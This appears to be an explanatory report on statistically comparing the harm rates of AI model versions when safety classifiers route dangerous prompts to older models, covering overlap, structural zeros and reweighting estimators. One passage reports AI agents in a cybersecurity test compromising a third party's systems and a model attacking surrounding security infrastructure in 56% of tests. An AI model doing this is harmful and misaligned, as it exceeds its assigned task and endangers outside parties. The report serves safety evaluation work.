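# Comparing AI model versions on rare dangerous prompts that only one version has seen

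## The comparison, and how dangerous prompts come to reach only one version

A safety comparison of AI model versions is meant to show whether a new version gives harmful responses less often than its predecessor. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They take a prompt, which is the user's message together with any files and earlier messages, and produce a response. Developers replace these models every few months, and each time they have to judge whether the replacement is safer. Their evidence comes from tests before release and from logs of real prompts and responses afterwards.

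Two model versions are fairly easy to compare when both have answered the same kinds of prompt. Often they have not, and the missing kinds tend to be the most dangerous, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. These requests are rare, and developers deliberately keep them away from their most capable models. A developer can therefore have millions of logged responses from the new version and none to the requests that worry it most. Statisticians knew of this problem long before language models existed. In causal inference, researchers estimate the effect of a treatment from records in which some kinds of patient never received it. In off-policy evaluation, they estimate how a new decision rule would perform from records that an older rule produced.

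### The quantity to estimate

OpenAI made a typical claim in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its model GPT-6 Astra. It said that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenging requests from real use and from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Whether that makes Astra safer in everyday use depends on how common such requests are. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer document on the model's testing, OpenAI says it built its benchmarks from production data around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The claim therefore concerns one mix of difficult prompts. If a version does better on everyday prompts and worse on the rarest ones, whether it scores better overall depends on how many of the rare ones are in the mix.

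The *target prompt distribution* is the mix of prompts on which a developer compares the two versions. It could be last month's traffic, the traffic the developer expects next year, or a hard set like OpenAI's. The choice depends on what the developer wants to know, not on a statistical rule.

A *prompt type* is a group of prompts that the comparison treats as alike, such as "dangerous cybersecurity requests". Some grouping is necessary because users rarely write identical prompts. A version's *harm rate* is the share of prompts, of one type or overall, to which it gives a harmful response. A nasty joke counts as much as working malware unless the developer narrows its definition of harm.

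An *estimand* is the exact quantity that someone sets out to estimate. The word keeps that quantity apart from the estimate, which is the number that comes out of the data. For the comparison of two versions, the estimand is a difference in harm rates over the target distribution:

D = Σ p(x) × [new harm rate on x − old harm rate on x]

Here x is a prompt type, p(x) is that type's share of the target distribution, and Σ is the sum over all types. For each type, the formula subtracts the predecessor's harm rate from the new version's and multiplies the difference by p(x). A negative D means the new version is safer overall. D cannot be calculated if either version's harm rate is missing for any type.

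### An example with three prompt types

The following numbers are invented. A developer divides its target distribution into ordinary prompts, borderline prompts (such as a student's question about how a known virus spreads) and dangerous prompts. The developer has an older version with a long record and a new version that is partway through its release.

| Prompt type | Share of target distribution | Predecessor's harm rate | New version's harm rate | Exposure probability |
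|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| Borderline | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| Dangerous | 0.1% | 5% | unknown | 0 |

The *exposure probability* in the last column is the share of prompts of a given type that went to the new version. During the release, the developer randomly assigned half of the ordinary prompts to the new version but, as a precaution, only one in five of the borderline prompts. A safety classifier sent every dangerous prompt to the predecessor, so their exposure probability was zero. This violates overlap, the condition that every prompt type in the target distribution had some chance of reaching each version.

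Out of 100,000 prompts to the predecessor, 99,000 are ordinary and produce 9.9 harmful responses, 900 are borderline and produce 4.5, and 100 are dangerous and produce 5, for a total of 19.4. Dangerous prompts are one in a thousand but account for about a quarter of the harmful responses. For the new version, ordinary prompts produce 4.95 harmful responses and borderline ones 2.7, for a subtotal of 7.65. Its full total can't be calculated because it has not seen any dangerous prompts.

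Comparing the two logs directly, without the formula, would be misleading. Of every million prompts, the predecessor answered 495,000 ordinary, 7,200 borderline and 1,000 dangerous ones, and about 135 of its responses were harmful, a rate of 26.9 per 100,000. The new version answered 495,000 ordinary and 1,800 borderline prompts, and about 30 of its responses were harmful, a rate of 6.1 per 100,000. The new version therefore looks more than four times as safe, but it is not known to be more than twice as safe on any prompt type. The rest of the apparent gain comes from the predecessor having received all of the dangerous prompts and most of the borderline ones.

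### Fallback routing

*Fallback routing* is a common cause of zeros like the one in the example. It sends requests that a safety classifier flags to an older or less capable model. The classifier is a separate automated system that sorts prompts or responses by how dangerous they look.

In February 2026, OpenAI used fallback routing for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. According to *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI page for developers, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which has weaker hacking skills. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". It began by checking whole accounts and planned to move to checking single requests in most cases. Under account-level checks,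 a security researcher who trips the monitor may have harmless questions sent to GPT-5.2 too, so which model receives a prompt depends on the account as well as the prompt.

The monitor worked in two stages, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. A fast classifier picked out content related to cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then classified that content as low-risk dual use (legitimate or educational work that someone could misuse), high-risk dual use (such as complex exploitation techniques or large-scale scanning) or a harmful action (such as stealing credentials from other people's systems). These categories are effectively prompt types. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the user prompts that were high-risk or harmful, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged belonged in those two categories.

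The classifier's false alarms fill the older model's log with harmless prompts that look dangerous. Its misses let some dangerous prompts reach the new version, but these don't give the developer the data it needs. They are the prompts that the classifier failed to recognise, perhaps because someone had disguised them well, so they are a poor sample of dangerous prompts in general.

Anthropic made fallback a central part of its most capable public releases. When it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it used classifiers to send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. It tuned the classifiers to be cautious and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure does not measure the share of dangerous prompts in the target distribution, because a session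 can contain many prompts and, by the company's account, some of the triggers were false alarms.

The classifiers have changed several times since then. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, adds a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips. It also says the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A document that accompanies an innocent message can therefore trigger a fallback, and sorting prompts by the user's typed words alone will misidentify which version received which kind of prompt.

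On 7 August Anthropic loosened its biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5 could now answer everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

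Suppose a developer had treated "biology" as a single prompt type throughout. After August, its log would contain many more biology answers from Fable 5, and the exposure probability for the type would look adequate. But almost all of the new answers would be to harmless questions that the change let through, and the exposure probability for dangerous biology prompts would still be close to zero. A log that runs across August therefore mixes two sets of exposure probabilities, and the developer has to know which setting applied on which day.

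The rules for the latest models, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, are these:

| Model the user chose | Flagged request | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Biology | Opus 5 answers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
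| Claude Opus 5.5 | Dual-use biology; some frontier model development | Opus 5 answers |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Block, no fallback |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, through OpenAI's API | Suspicious cybersecurity activity | Error message or temporary loss of access |

The API is the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. Anthropic's API customers get the fallback only if they configure it. Otherwise, a flagged request comes back without an answer.

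In biology, Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 match the invented example almost exactly, since Opus 5 answers the flagged requests and Opus 5.5 does not. The situation is worse in offensive cybersecurity, where flagged requests to either version go to Opus 4.8, so the comparison lacks a harm rate for both versions instead of just one. The same is true of Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 in both cybersecurity and biology.

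OpenAI has moved towards a different arrangement. Its guidance for GPT-5.6 described an additional automated check on some cybersecurity and biology requests, after which the response either continued or did not appear. Users could choose to retry with Luna, a faster and less capable GPT-5.6 model, but the check would not switch models silently. A later version of the guidance, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer includes the offer of Luna. The difference between withholding and rerouting also affects the evidence, because a developer that generates the new version's response before withholding it can at least keep a record of that response, whereas if the prompt is rerouted beforehand, the new version never produces one.

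Identifying which model produced an answer takes some care. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers published on the day of the model's launch, warns that any analysis based on the model the customer requested will be wrong whenever a fallback occurred. The guide also explains that after a fallback, later turns in the conversation may go straight to Opus 4.8 without the marker that normally shows a switch, and only the record of each model's usage reveals this. If the classifier steps in halfway through a streamed response, Opus 4.8 continues from the text Fable 5 had already written, so the log has to preserve the boundary for anyone to tell which model wrote a harmful sentence.

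### Vetted users, later threats and new tools

Developers let some people use their most capable models for work that looks dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic first offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI started a similar scheme, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), that let security professionals verify their identity to use models for potentially high-risk work. Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that only a small group of testers could at first use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

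So the new version does receive prompts about exploits and malware, from people the developer has vetted. This evidence is useful but a weak substitute for the missing harm rate, because vetting changes both the mix of prompts and what counts as harm. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for working code that exploits a published software flaw. With default access, the system flags the chat or GPT-5.5 declines and offers a defensive alternative. With trusted access, the model writes the exploit, which a defender may need to check that a repair works. A third tier, GPT-5.5-Cyber, allows even more because OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive. Exploit code that is a good answer for a vetted defender would be harmful to give a stranger, so a harm rate from the vetted group does not apply to the public.

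A gap can also open in the opposite direction. If a new method of attack appears after the developer retires the older model, the log will hold only the new version's responses to it. A developer that still has the old model can avoid this by testing both versions. After AI agents running a cybersecurity test compromised a third party's systems, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI ran it on both models without their production safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests that simulated the original environment, and Astra never did.

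New tools have a similar effect. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. A prompt type such as "instructions to an agent that works unattended for days" may have no counterpart in the logs of a predecessor that people used mainly for conversation. One could give the predecessor the new tools and test it, but it is unclear whether anyone needs a comparison with "GPT-5.6 Sol with dots". It may be better to leave such prompts out of the target distribution and report that they were excluded.

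### The deployed system and the bare model

Whether the unknown cell in the example matters depends on what "the new version" means. It can mean the deployed system that the public uses, which consists of the new model, its classifier and its fallback, or it can mean the new model alone, answering every prompt itself.

The developer knows the deployed system's harm rate on dangerous prompts because the predecessor answers them, and its rate is 5%. Once the new version has taken over all of the ordinary and borderline traffic, the total is 4.95 + 2.7 + 5 = 12.65 harmful responses per 100,000 prompts. The estimand D is then 12.65 − 19.4 = −6.75 per 100,000, a fall of about a third. All of this reduction comes from ordinary and borderline prompts, since the same model answers the dangerous ones before and after.

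For the bare model, the total is 7.65 harmful responses per 100,000 prompts, plus one more for each percentage point of the new version's harm rate on dangerous prompts. The developer's log contains no information about that rate.

A system that blocked dangerous prompts outright would have a total of 7.65, lower than the system with the fallback, although both use the same new model. So the choice between blocking and falling back can affect the result almost as much as changing the model did. But blocking leaves legitimate users who trip the classifier with no answer.

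The clearest published measurements of the gap between system and model are of skill rather than harm. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the independent tester Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5's safeguards refused, and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it, a drop from second place to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, where few questions triggered the safeguards, the score only fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. A stable average over a broad mix of questions can hide a large drop on one type, and the same is true of an average harm rate.

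Neither GPQA figure measures Fable 5 alone, because the higher one includes answers from Opus 4.8 and the lower one counts refusals as wrong answers. Other testers tried to isolate Fable 5 by keeping only the tasks it had finished without Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those, compared with a 17.6% pass rate on the tasks Opus 4.8 had taken over. The whole difference can't be credited to Fable 5, because the tasks that the classifier diverted to Opus 4.8 may have been harder.

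Developers' own documents switch between the two estimands, usually with a note saying so. OpenAI runs the safety benchmarks in Astra's system card on the bare model, "without system-level safeguards", because it wants the underlying behaviour to meet its standard. Anthropic gives most scores for Fable 5.2 with safeguards on, but the cybersecurity figures in the same table come from Mythos 5.2 and from Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 had complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-turn cybersecurity requests. That result reflects the safeguards, so it is good news about the system but hardly evidence of what the model would do without them.

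The estimand a developer needs depends on the decision it faces. For a release with the fallback in place, that is the system's harm rate, which is favourable in the example. But this result assumes that the classifier catches every dangerous prompt. The new version answers any prompts the classifier misses, so the system's harm rate also depends on the bare model's behaviour. If the classifier missed one in ten, the predecessor's harm on dangerous prompts would fall to 4.5 per 100,000, but ten dangerous prompts in every 100,000 would reach the new version. If the new version answered half of those harmfully, the total would be 17.15 instead of 12.65, and most of the improvement would be gone.

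Loosening a classifier requires knowing the bare model's harm rate on the prompts that the change would let through. For example, the safety of Anthropic's August update depended on how Fable 5 handles everyday medical questions. The model's behaviour on requests for dangerous viruses mattered only to the extent that the new classifier might let some through. Withdrawing the fallback model raises the same problem even if the classifier doesn't change. If the predecessor goes out of service, something else has to answer or refuse the dangerous prompts, and the 5% no longer applies.

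Open access requires the most information. A developer that removed the safeguards for everyone, or published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which would let anyone run it on their own machines), would need the bare model's harm rate on every prompt type. It would probably also need a new target distribution, because people the classifier now turns away would have a reason to come back, and the dangerous share of prompts would not stay at 0.1%.

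## Overlap, and what is lost without it

The developer in the example knows five of the six harm rates it needs. A log can supply all six only if overlap holds. Write e(x) for the exposure probability of prompt type x and p(x), as before, for its share of the target distribution. The condition is then:

0 < e(x) < 1 for every x with p(x) > 0

If e(x) is 0, the new version never receives that type of prompt, and if e(x) is 1, the predecessor never does. In the example, the condition fails only because dangerous prompts never reach the new version. Every type of prompt had some chance of reaching the predecessor, so the log is enough to work out the predecessor's total of 19.4 harmful responses per 100,000 prompts.

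No log is large enough to make up for a single empty cell. To see why, imagine two worlds. In World A the new version never responds harmfully to a dangerous prompt, and in World B it always does. The users, the classifier and the other five harm rates are the same in both.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| New version's harm rate on dangerous prompts | 0% | 100% |
| Dangerous prompts that reach the new version | none | none |
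| New version's harmful responses per 100,000 | 7.65 | 107.65 |
| Predecessor's harmful responses per 100,000 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| D per 100,000 | −11.75 | +88.25 |

Each entry in the log records a prompt type, the version that answered and whether the response was harmful. The probability that an entry records a harmful response from the new version to a dangerous prompt is the share of dangerous prompts, times their exposure probability, times the new version's harm rate on them, h. This is 0.001 × 0 × h, which is zero whatever h is. No other kind of entry has a probability that depends on h, so every possible log has the same probability in both worlds.

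A statistical method's answer depends only on the log, so the method has to behave identically in both worlds. If its answer settles on −11.75 as the log grows, it is right in World A and wrong by 100 per 100,000 in World B. Because the two true values are 100 apart, any answer, including the midpoint, is off by at least 50 per 100,000 in one of the worlds, an error more than twice the predecessor's entire total.

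World B seems implausible because few developers would release a model that complied with every dangerous request. But that judgment relies on knowledge of how the developer trained and tested the model, which is not in the log. The proof also works with less extreme worlds. Harm rates of 2% and 30% would produce identical logs, and D would be negative in one case and positive in the other.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, proved a similar result for systems such as recommenders, which receive a request, choose an action and earn a reward. They call the actions that the logging system never chose "blind spots". Their proof gives every logged action the lowest possible reward and every missing action the highest. A standard method that learns from the log can then pick a poor policy (a rule for choosing actions) even with unlimited data. In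 their illustration, rewards run from −1 to 0, and the method may prefer a policy worth −0.7 to one worth −0.1 if the worse policy makes at least 60% of its choices in the blind spots. They attribute the failure to bias, so the usual techniques for reducing noise in an estimate do not fix it. In this report's example, the action is the choice of which version answers, and the blind spot is the new version answering a dangerous prompt.

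Some statisticians doubt that it makes sense to ask what would have happened under a treatment that a person could never have had. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, mentions this philosophical difficulty. It mostly doesn't arise for language models, because anyone with access to the new version can send it a dangerous prompt and read the answer. The new version's harm rate on dangerous prompts can therefore be measured, even though the log doesn't contain it.

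### Structural and chance zeros

A prompt type can be missing from one version's log because of a rule or because of luck. A *structural zero* comes from a rule, like the classifier's in the example. Medicine has many structural zeros. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke, when current guidelines rule out clot-dissolving drugs. A hospital that follows the guidelines can collect records for decades without giving the drugs to any of these patients.

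A *chance zero* is a type of prompt that could have reached the version but happened not to. If a type makes up one in a million prompts, the probability that a sample of a million prompts contains none of them is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. With three million prompts it falls to 5%, and with ten million to about 0.005%. These figures are for the whole log. If only a fifth of the type goes to the new version, the developer needs five times as many prompts to be equally sure that the new version has answered at least one. One answer is also not enough to estimate a harm rate. Collecting a hundred answers from the new version at an exposure probability of 0.2 would take about 500 million prompts.

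That takes a lot of resources, but it is possible. With the structural zero in the example, however, the new version has answered no dangerous prompts, whether the log contains a million prompts (about 1,000 of them dangerous) or a billion (about a million dangerous).

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, describe a structural zero as a problem of identifiability (even unlimited data would not determine the answer) and a chance zero as one of estimability (the sample is too thin). They also show that the data cannot reveal which kind an analyst is facing, so only background knowledge can. In their invented table, all 15 people in one group took the action under study. Perhaps nobody in that group could have done otherwise, or perhaps each person had a 1% chance of not taking it, in which case the probability that all 15 would take it is about 86%. A developer is better placed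 than an epidemiologist to tell which kind of zero it has, because it wrote the routing rules and can look them up, though an outside researcher working from a published log can't.

The boundary is less clear when a rule is sometimes broken. Zivich and colleagues mention penicillin, which doctors occasionally give by mistake to patients who are allergic to it. The probability isn't quite zero, but they still count this as a structural violation, and their formal condition requires every exposure probability to exceed some small positive threshold. Safety classifiers make similar mistakes. If the classifier in the example missed 1% of dangerous prompts, about ten in every million prompts would be dangerous ones that reached the new version, and a log of a billion prompts would contain 10,000 of them. The cell would look well filled, but a classifier's misses are a poor sample of dangerous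 prompts, and the two-worlds argument would still apply to the other 99%.

Software can also hide a structural zero. Analysts often estimate exposure probabilities with a statistical model instead of counting cases, and the most common choice, logistic regression, can't return a probability of exactly zero. It would give dangerous prompts a small positive exposure probability, as if a few might have gone to the other version. Zivich and colleagues show how much can depend on the choice of model and settings. For the same table, a random forest (a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees) gives estimates close to those of logistic regression if each final group must contain at least ten cases, but allowing groups of five can produce a probability of zero and so a division by zero. Smoothing away a zero is reasonable if the zero arose by chance and the neighbouring groups are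 similar, but it only conceals the problem when the zero is structural.

Matsouaka and Zhou (2020) add in *Causal inference in absence of positivity* that a structural zero remains a problem even if the exposure probabilities are modelled better or known exactly. They think medical researchers often lose little by leaving out patients with structural zeros, since nobody needs to know, for example, how breastfeeding would affect infants whose mothers cannot breastfeed. The same reasoning applies to the deployed system, in which the new version isn't supposed to answer dangerous prompts, but not to a developer thinking of removing the classifier, for whom the excluded cases are the main concern.

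### How finely to divide the prompts

Whether overlap holds depends on how the developer groups prompts into types. Users rarely send the same long message twice, so if the developer treated every distinct text as its own type, nearly every type would contain one prompt, answered by only one version.

For ordinary prompts, these zeros would be due to chance. The developer assigned the prompts at random, so each text had an exposure probability of 0.5 even though the log shows only one outcome. Grouping them loses nothing essential. Flagged prompts are different because the classifier routes them based on their text, so their exposure probability given the full text is 0 or 1.

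D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) studied the general form of this problem in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Researchers like to adjust for as many characteristics as they can, since that makes it more plausible that they are comparing like with like. But every added characteristic also makes it easier to predict who received which treatment, and overlap requires that nobody can predict this perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues mostly work with *strict overlap*, which requires every exposure probability to lie between some fixed η and 1 − η. Many modern estimators need strict overlap for their accuracy guarantees.

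"Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates" shows that strict overlap is very restrictive when prompts have many features. Suppose prompts have 100 independent features, each scaled to a standard deviation of one, and half of the prompts go to each version. If every exposure probability is between 10% and 90%, the paper's bound implies that the two groups' feature means can differ by at most about 0.27 standard deviations, averaged over the features. With 10,000 features, the limit is about 0.027. Random assignment satisfies strict overlap because the groups then differ only by chance. A router that responds to the content of prompts will often violate it.

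Their work also yields a simple check. Under strict overlap, no classifier can guess from the prompt which version received it with an accuracy above 1 − η. So if a classifier guessed correctly for 95% of prompts, some exposure probabilities would have to be 5% or less, or 95% or more. But low accuracy doesn't show that overlap holds. In the example, the best possible classifier guesses correctly for half of the ordinary prompts, 80% of the borderline ones and all of the dangerous ones. Its overall accuracy is only 50.3%, although overlap fails completely for the dangerous prompts, which matter most. Rare types hardly affect an average, so the developer has to run the check on each type separately.

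One response to fine types is to discard details that predict the route but have no bearing on harm. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) presents a method for this, using the example of whether polite emails get faster replies than rude ones. An email's topic may influence both its tone and the speed of the reply, so the comparison has to be between emails on similar topics. Comparing only emails with identical text would hold the topic constant, but it would also leave no difference in tone. Gui and Veitch train a language model to predict from each text the outcome if the email is polite and the outcome if it is rude, and they treat emails with the same pair of predictions as alike. These predictions keep the information that matters for the reply and drop wording that only reveals the tone.

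Something similar could work for parts of a fallback log. Under OpenAI's account-level checks, a flagged security researcher's harmless questions may go to the older model. The account predicts the route but probably has little effect on whether an answer to a harmless question is harmful, so the developer can ignore the account and pool these questions with everyone else's. The method fails for dangerous prompts because the classifier routes by danger, and danger also makes a harmful response likely. If the developer keeps the information about danger, it predicts the route perfectly. If the developer drops it, the groups no longer contain similar prompts. Gui and Veitch's theorem requires overlap in the information that remains after the discarding, and the dangerous prompts have no such overlap.

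Coarse types, by contrast, make overlap appear where it doesn't exist. Suppose the developer in the example merges borderline and dangerous prompts into one type called "sensitive", which makes up 1% of the target distribution. The exposure probability of the merged type is 0.18, well above zero, and every cell of the table now has data. Of every million prompts, the predecessor answered 8,200 sensitive ones, 86 of them harmfully, a rate of 1.05%. The new version answered 1,800, 5.4 of them harmfully, a rate of 0.3%. Putting these rates into the formula gives D = −12.4 per 100,000.

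That answer is impossible because D cannot be lower than −11.75, its value in World A, where the new version never fails on a dangerous prompt. The merged calculation gives a lower value because it applies the new version's rate on borderline prompts to the dangerous ones. It also overstates the predecessor's rate, since the predecessor received all the dangerous prompts but only 80% of the borderline ones.

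This mistake is easy to make with real product categories. Anthropic lets Opus 5.5 write secure code, scan source code for vulnerabilities and triage security issues, but says that penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities can trigger the fallback. Anthropic also says Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop every request in a "prohibited use" category that includes ransomware and wipers (programs that destroy data). Counting "cybersecurity" as one type would therefore mislead a developer in the same way as counting "biology" as one type after Anthropic's August update.

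The routing rule is the safest guide for grouping prompts into types. D'Amour and colleagues restate an old result that the exposure probability is the coarsest summary of the characteristics that still makes the two groups comparable. Prompts with different exposure probabilities should therefore stay in separate types, unless the developer has good reason to think each version has the same harm rate on both. In the example, this would have kept borderline prompts (exposure probability 0.2) separate from dangerous ones (0).

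A developer that doesn't know the routing rule needs to diagnose a lack of overlap from the data. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010) propose the parametric bootstrap for this in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*. The analyst fits two models to the log, one for which version receives a prompt and one for whether the response is harmful, and uses them to simulate many artificial logs. The true D is known in the simulation, so the analyst can apply the chosen method to each artificial log and see how far off it is on average. This check is useful because, as Petersen and colleagues warn, sparse data can bias an estimate without increasing its variance, so a narrow margin of error doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

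The simulation needs a harm rate for the new version on dangerous prompts, which the fitted model can only guess. The test can therefore show that a method would go wrong if the guess were right, but it can't show what D is. It also wouldn't catch the merged type, where the models would show no sign of a problem. Importance weights can look normal in that case too. Matsouaka, Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights*, advise analysts to find out how the data arose before examining them.

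### Problems that resemble a missing prompt type

Two versions can both have long records on a prompt type and still not be comparable if something that affects harm also affects which version people use. This problem is called *confounding*. Suppose half of all borderline prompts are disguised attempts to extract something dangerous and the other half are sincere. The two versions are equally safe, each with a harm rate of 0.9% on disguised prompts and 0.1% on sincere ones. If users choose their own version, and three-quarters of the disguised prompts but only a quarter of the sincere ones go to the predecessor, the logged harm rate will be 0.7% for the predecessor and 0.3% for the new version. The new version will then look more than twice as safe, even though the two are equally safe.

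Every cell has data here, but the comparison is confounded, so collecting more logs of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more precise. Random assignment removes the confounding, as does splitting the type into disguised and sincere prompts if the developer can tell them apart. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how researchers infer the effects of training choices from existing models, points out a drawback of splitting. Comparing within groups requires both treatments to appear in every group, which is much harder to satisfy than having both somewhere in the data. The developer therefore needs types fine enough to limit confounding but coarse enough for each to include prompts seen by both versions.

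A changed prompt mix is easier to deal with, because the developer only has to put new shares into the formula. If the share of dangerous prompts doubled to 0.2% at the expense of ordinary ones, and the predecessor's harm rates stayed the same, its total would rise from 19.4 to about 24.4 per 100,000. A test set chosen for past failures has its own mix and can be handled the same way. But new shares can't supply a missing harm rate, and the missing rate matters more when dangerous prompts are a larger share. If that share doubled, the values of D in World A and World B would differ by 200 per 100,000 instead of 100.

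The last problem arises when a developer tries to reuse the predecessor's responses to the dangerous prompts in the log. The developer might weight each response by how much more or less likely the new version is than the predecessor to write it, and so estimate the new version's harm rate without having it answer the prompts. This is the usual approach in off-policy evaluation, with the response as the action. It requires that the predecessor had some chance of writing any response the new version might write.

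*Prompt support* means a version has received a type of prompt, and *response support* means the version that produced the log could also have given the other version's answers. Either can exist without the other. If the predecessor refuses every request for a working exploit and the new version sometimes writes one, the predecessor's log contains the prompts but no exploit to grade. The developer needs response support only when it uses another model's answers. For the ordinary and borderline prompts in the example, it has the new version's own answers, so it doesn't need response support there.

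Language models usually give every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so they seem to satisfy response support automatically, but such small probabilities are little help in practice. If the predecessor gives each successive word half the probability that the new version gives it, a particular 100-word answer is about 10^30 times less likely to come from the predecessor, and no log will contain it. If a model is set to always choose the most likely word, its log shows only one answer to each prompt.

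Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, treat such deterministic logging as one of the hardest cases, along with entirely new actions that appear nowhere in the log, such as using a tool that only the new version has. They fill the gap with records from other settings, such as similar hospitals where doctors did try the treatment, and assume that part of its effect is the same in all of them. The nearest equivalent for a model developer is its group of vetted users, who are a poor stand-in for the public.

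## Reweighting when a prompt type is missing

Comparing the two logs directly made the new version look more than four times as safe, mainly because it had received few borderline prompts and no dangerous ones. The standard correction is reweighting, in which the developer counts some logged responses more heavily so that each version's responses represent the same mix of prompt types as the target distribution. This works well for the borderline prompts, but the new version has no responses to dangerous prompts to reweight, so the result depends on details of the formula unrelated to safety.

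### Two estimators and an empty cell

The *inverse-probability estimator* divides each response by the probability that a prompt of its type would reach the version that answered it. For the new version, the formula is:

V = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ / e(xᵢ)

The sum runs over the new version's responses, yᵢ is 1 if response i was harmful and 0 if not, and n is the number of prompts in the whole log, including those the predecessor answered. The importance weight is 1/e(xᵢ) for the new version and 1/(1 − e(xᵢ)) for the predecessor. If the mix of prompt types in the log differs from the target distribution, the developer also multiplies each weight by the type's share of the target divided by its share of the log.

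In the example, the new version gave about 24.75 harmful responses to ordinary prompts in a log of a million, each with a weight of 2, and 5.4 to borderline prompts, each with a weight of 5. The weighted total is 49.5 + 27 = 76.5 per million, or 7.65 per 100,000. The same calculation gives the correct rate for the predecessor, 19.4 per 100,000.

The estimator works because the exposure probability e(x) cancels. A prompt type x makes up a share p(x) of the log, a fraction e(x) of those prompts reaches the new version, and the new version responds harmfully to a fraction h(x) of the prompts it receives. Weighting divides by e(x), so the type contributes p(x) × e(x) × h(x) ÷ e(x) = p(x) × h(x) on average, which is the term needed in the formula for D. But if e(x) is zero, no prompts of that type reach the new version, and the type contributes zero whatever h(x) is.

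The inverse-probability estimator counts dangerous prompts as harmless for the new version. It puts D at 7.65 − 19.4 = −11.75 per 100,000, which is the value in World A and the most favourable to the new version that any harm rate on dangerous prompts could produce. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, in general, the estimator's bias is minus the expected reward on the actions missing from the log. Here the reward is harm, so the bias is minus the share of prompts that are dangerous times the new version's harm rate on them. If that rate were 5%, like the predecessor's, the estimate would be too low by 5 per 100,000.

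The missing type looks harmless only because the developer recorded harm as 1 and safety as 0. If it had recorded safe responses as 1 instead, the same log and formula would give the new version a weighted count of 998,923.5 safe responses per million. Its safety rate would be 99.892% and its harm rate 107.65 per 100,000, the same as in World B, where the new version complies with every dangerous request. D would be +88.25. Sachdeva and colleagues saw this effect in experiments on learning policies from logs of image-classification decisions and credit-card transactions. When they changed the reward scale from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], standard weighting produced much worse policies.

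The *self-normalised estimator* avoids this dependence on the scale. It divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V = Σ [yᵢ / e(xᵢ)] ÷ Σ [1 / e(xᵢ)]

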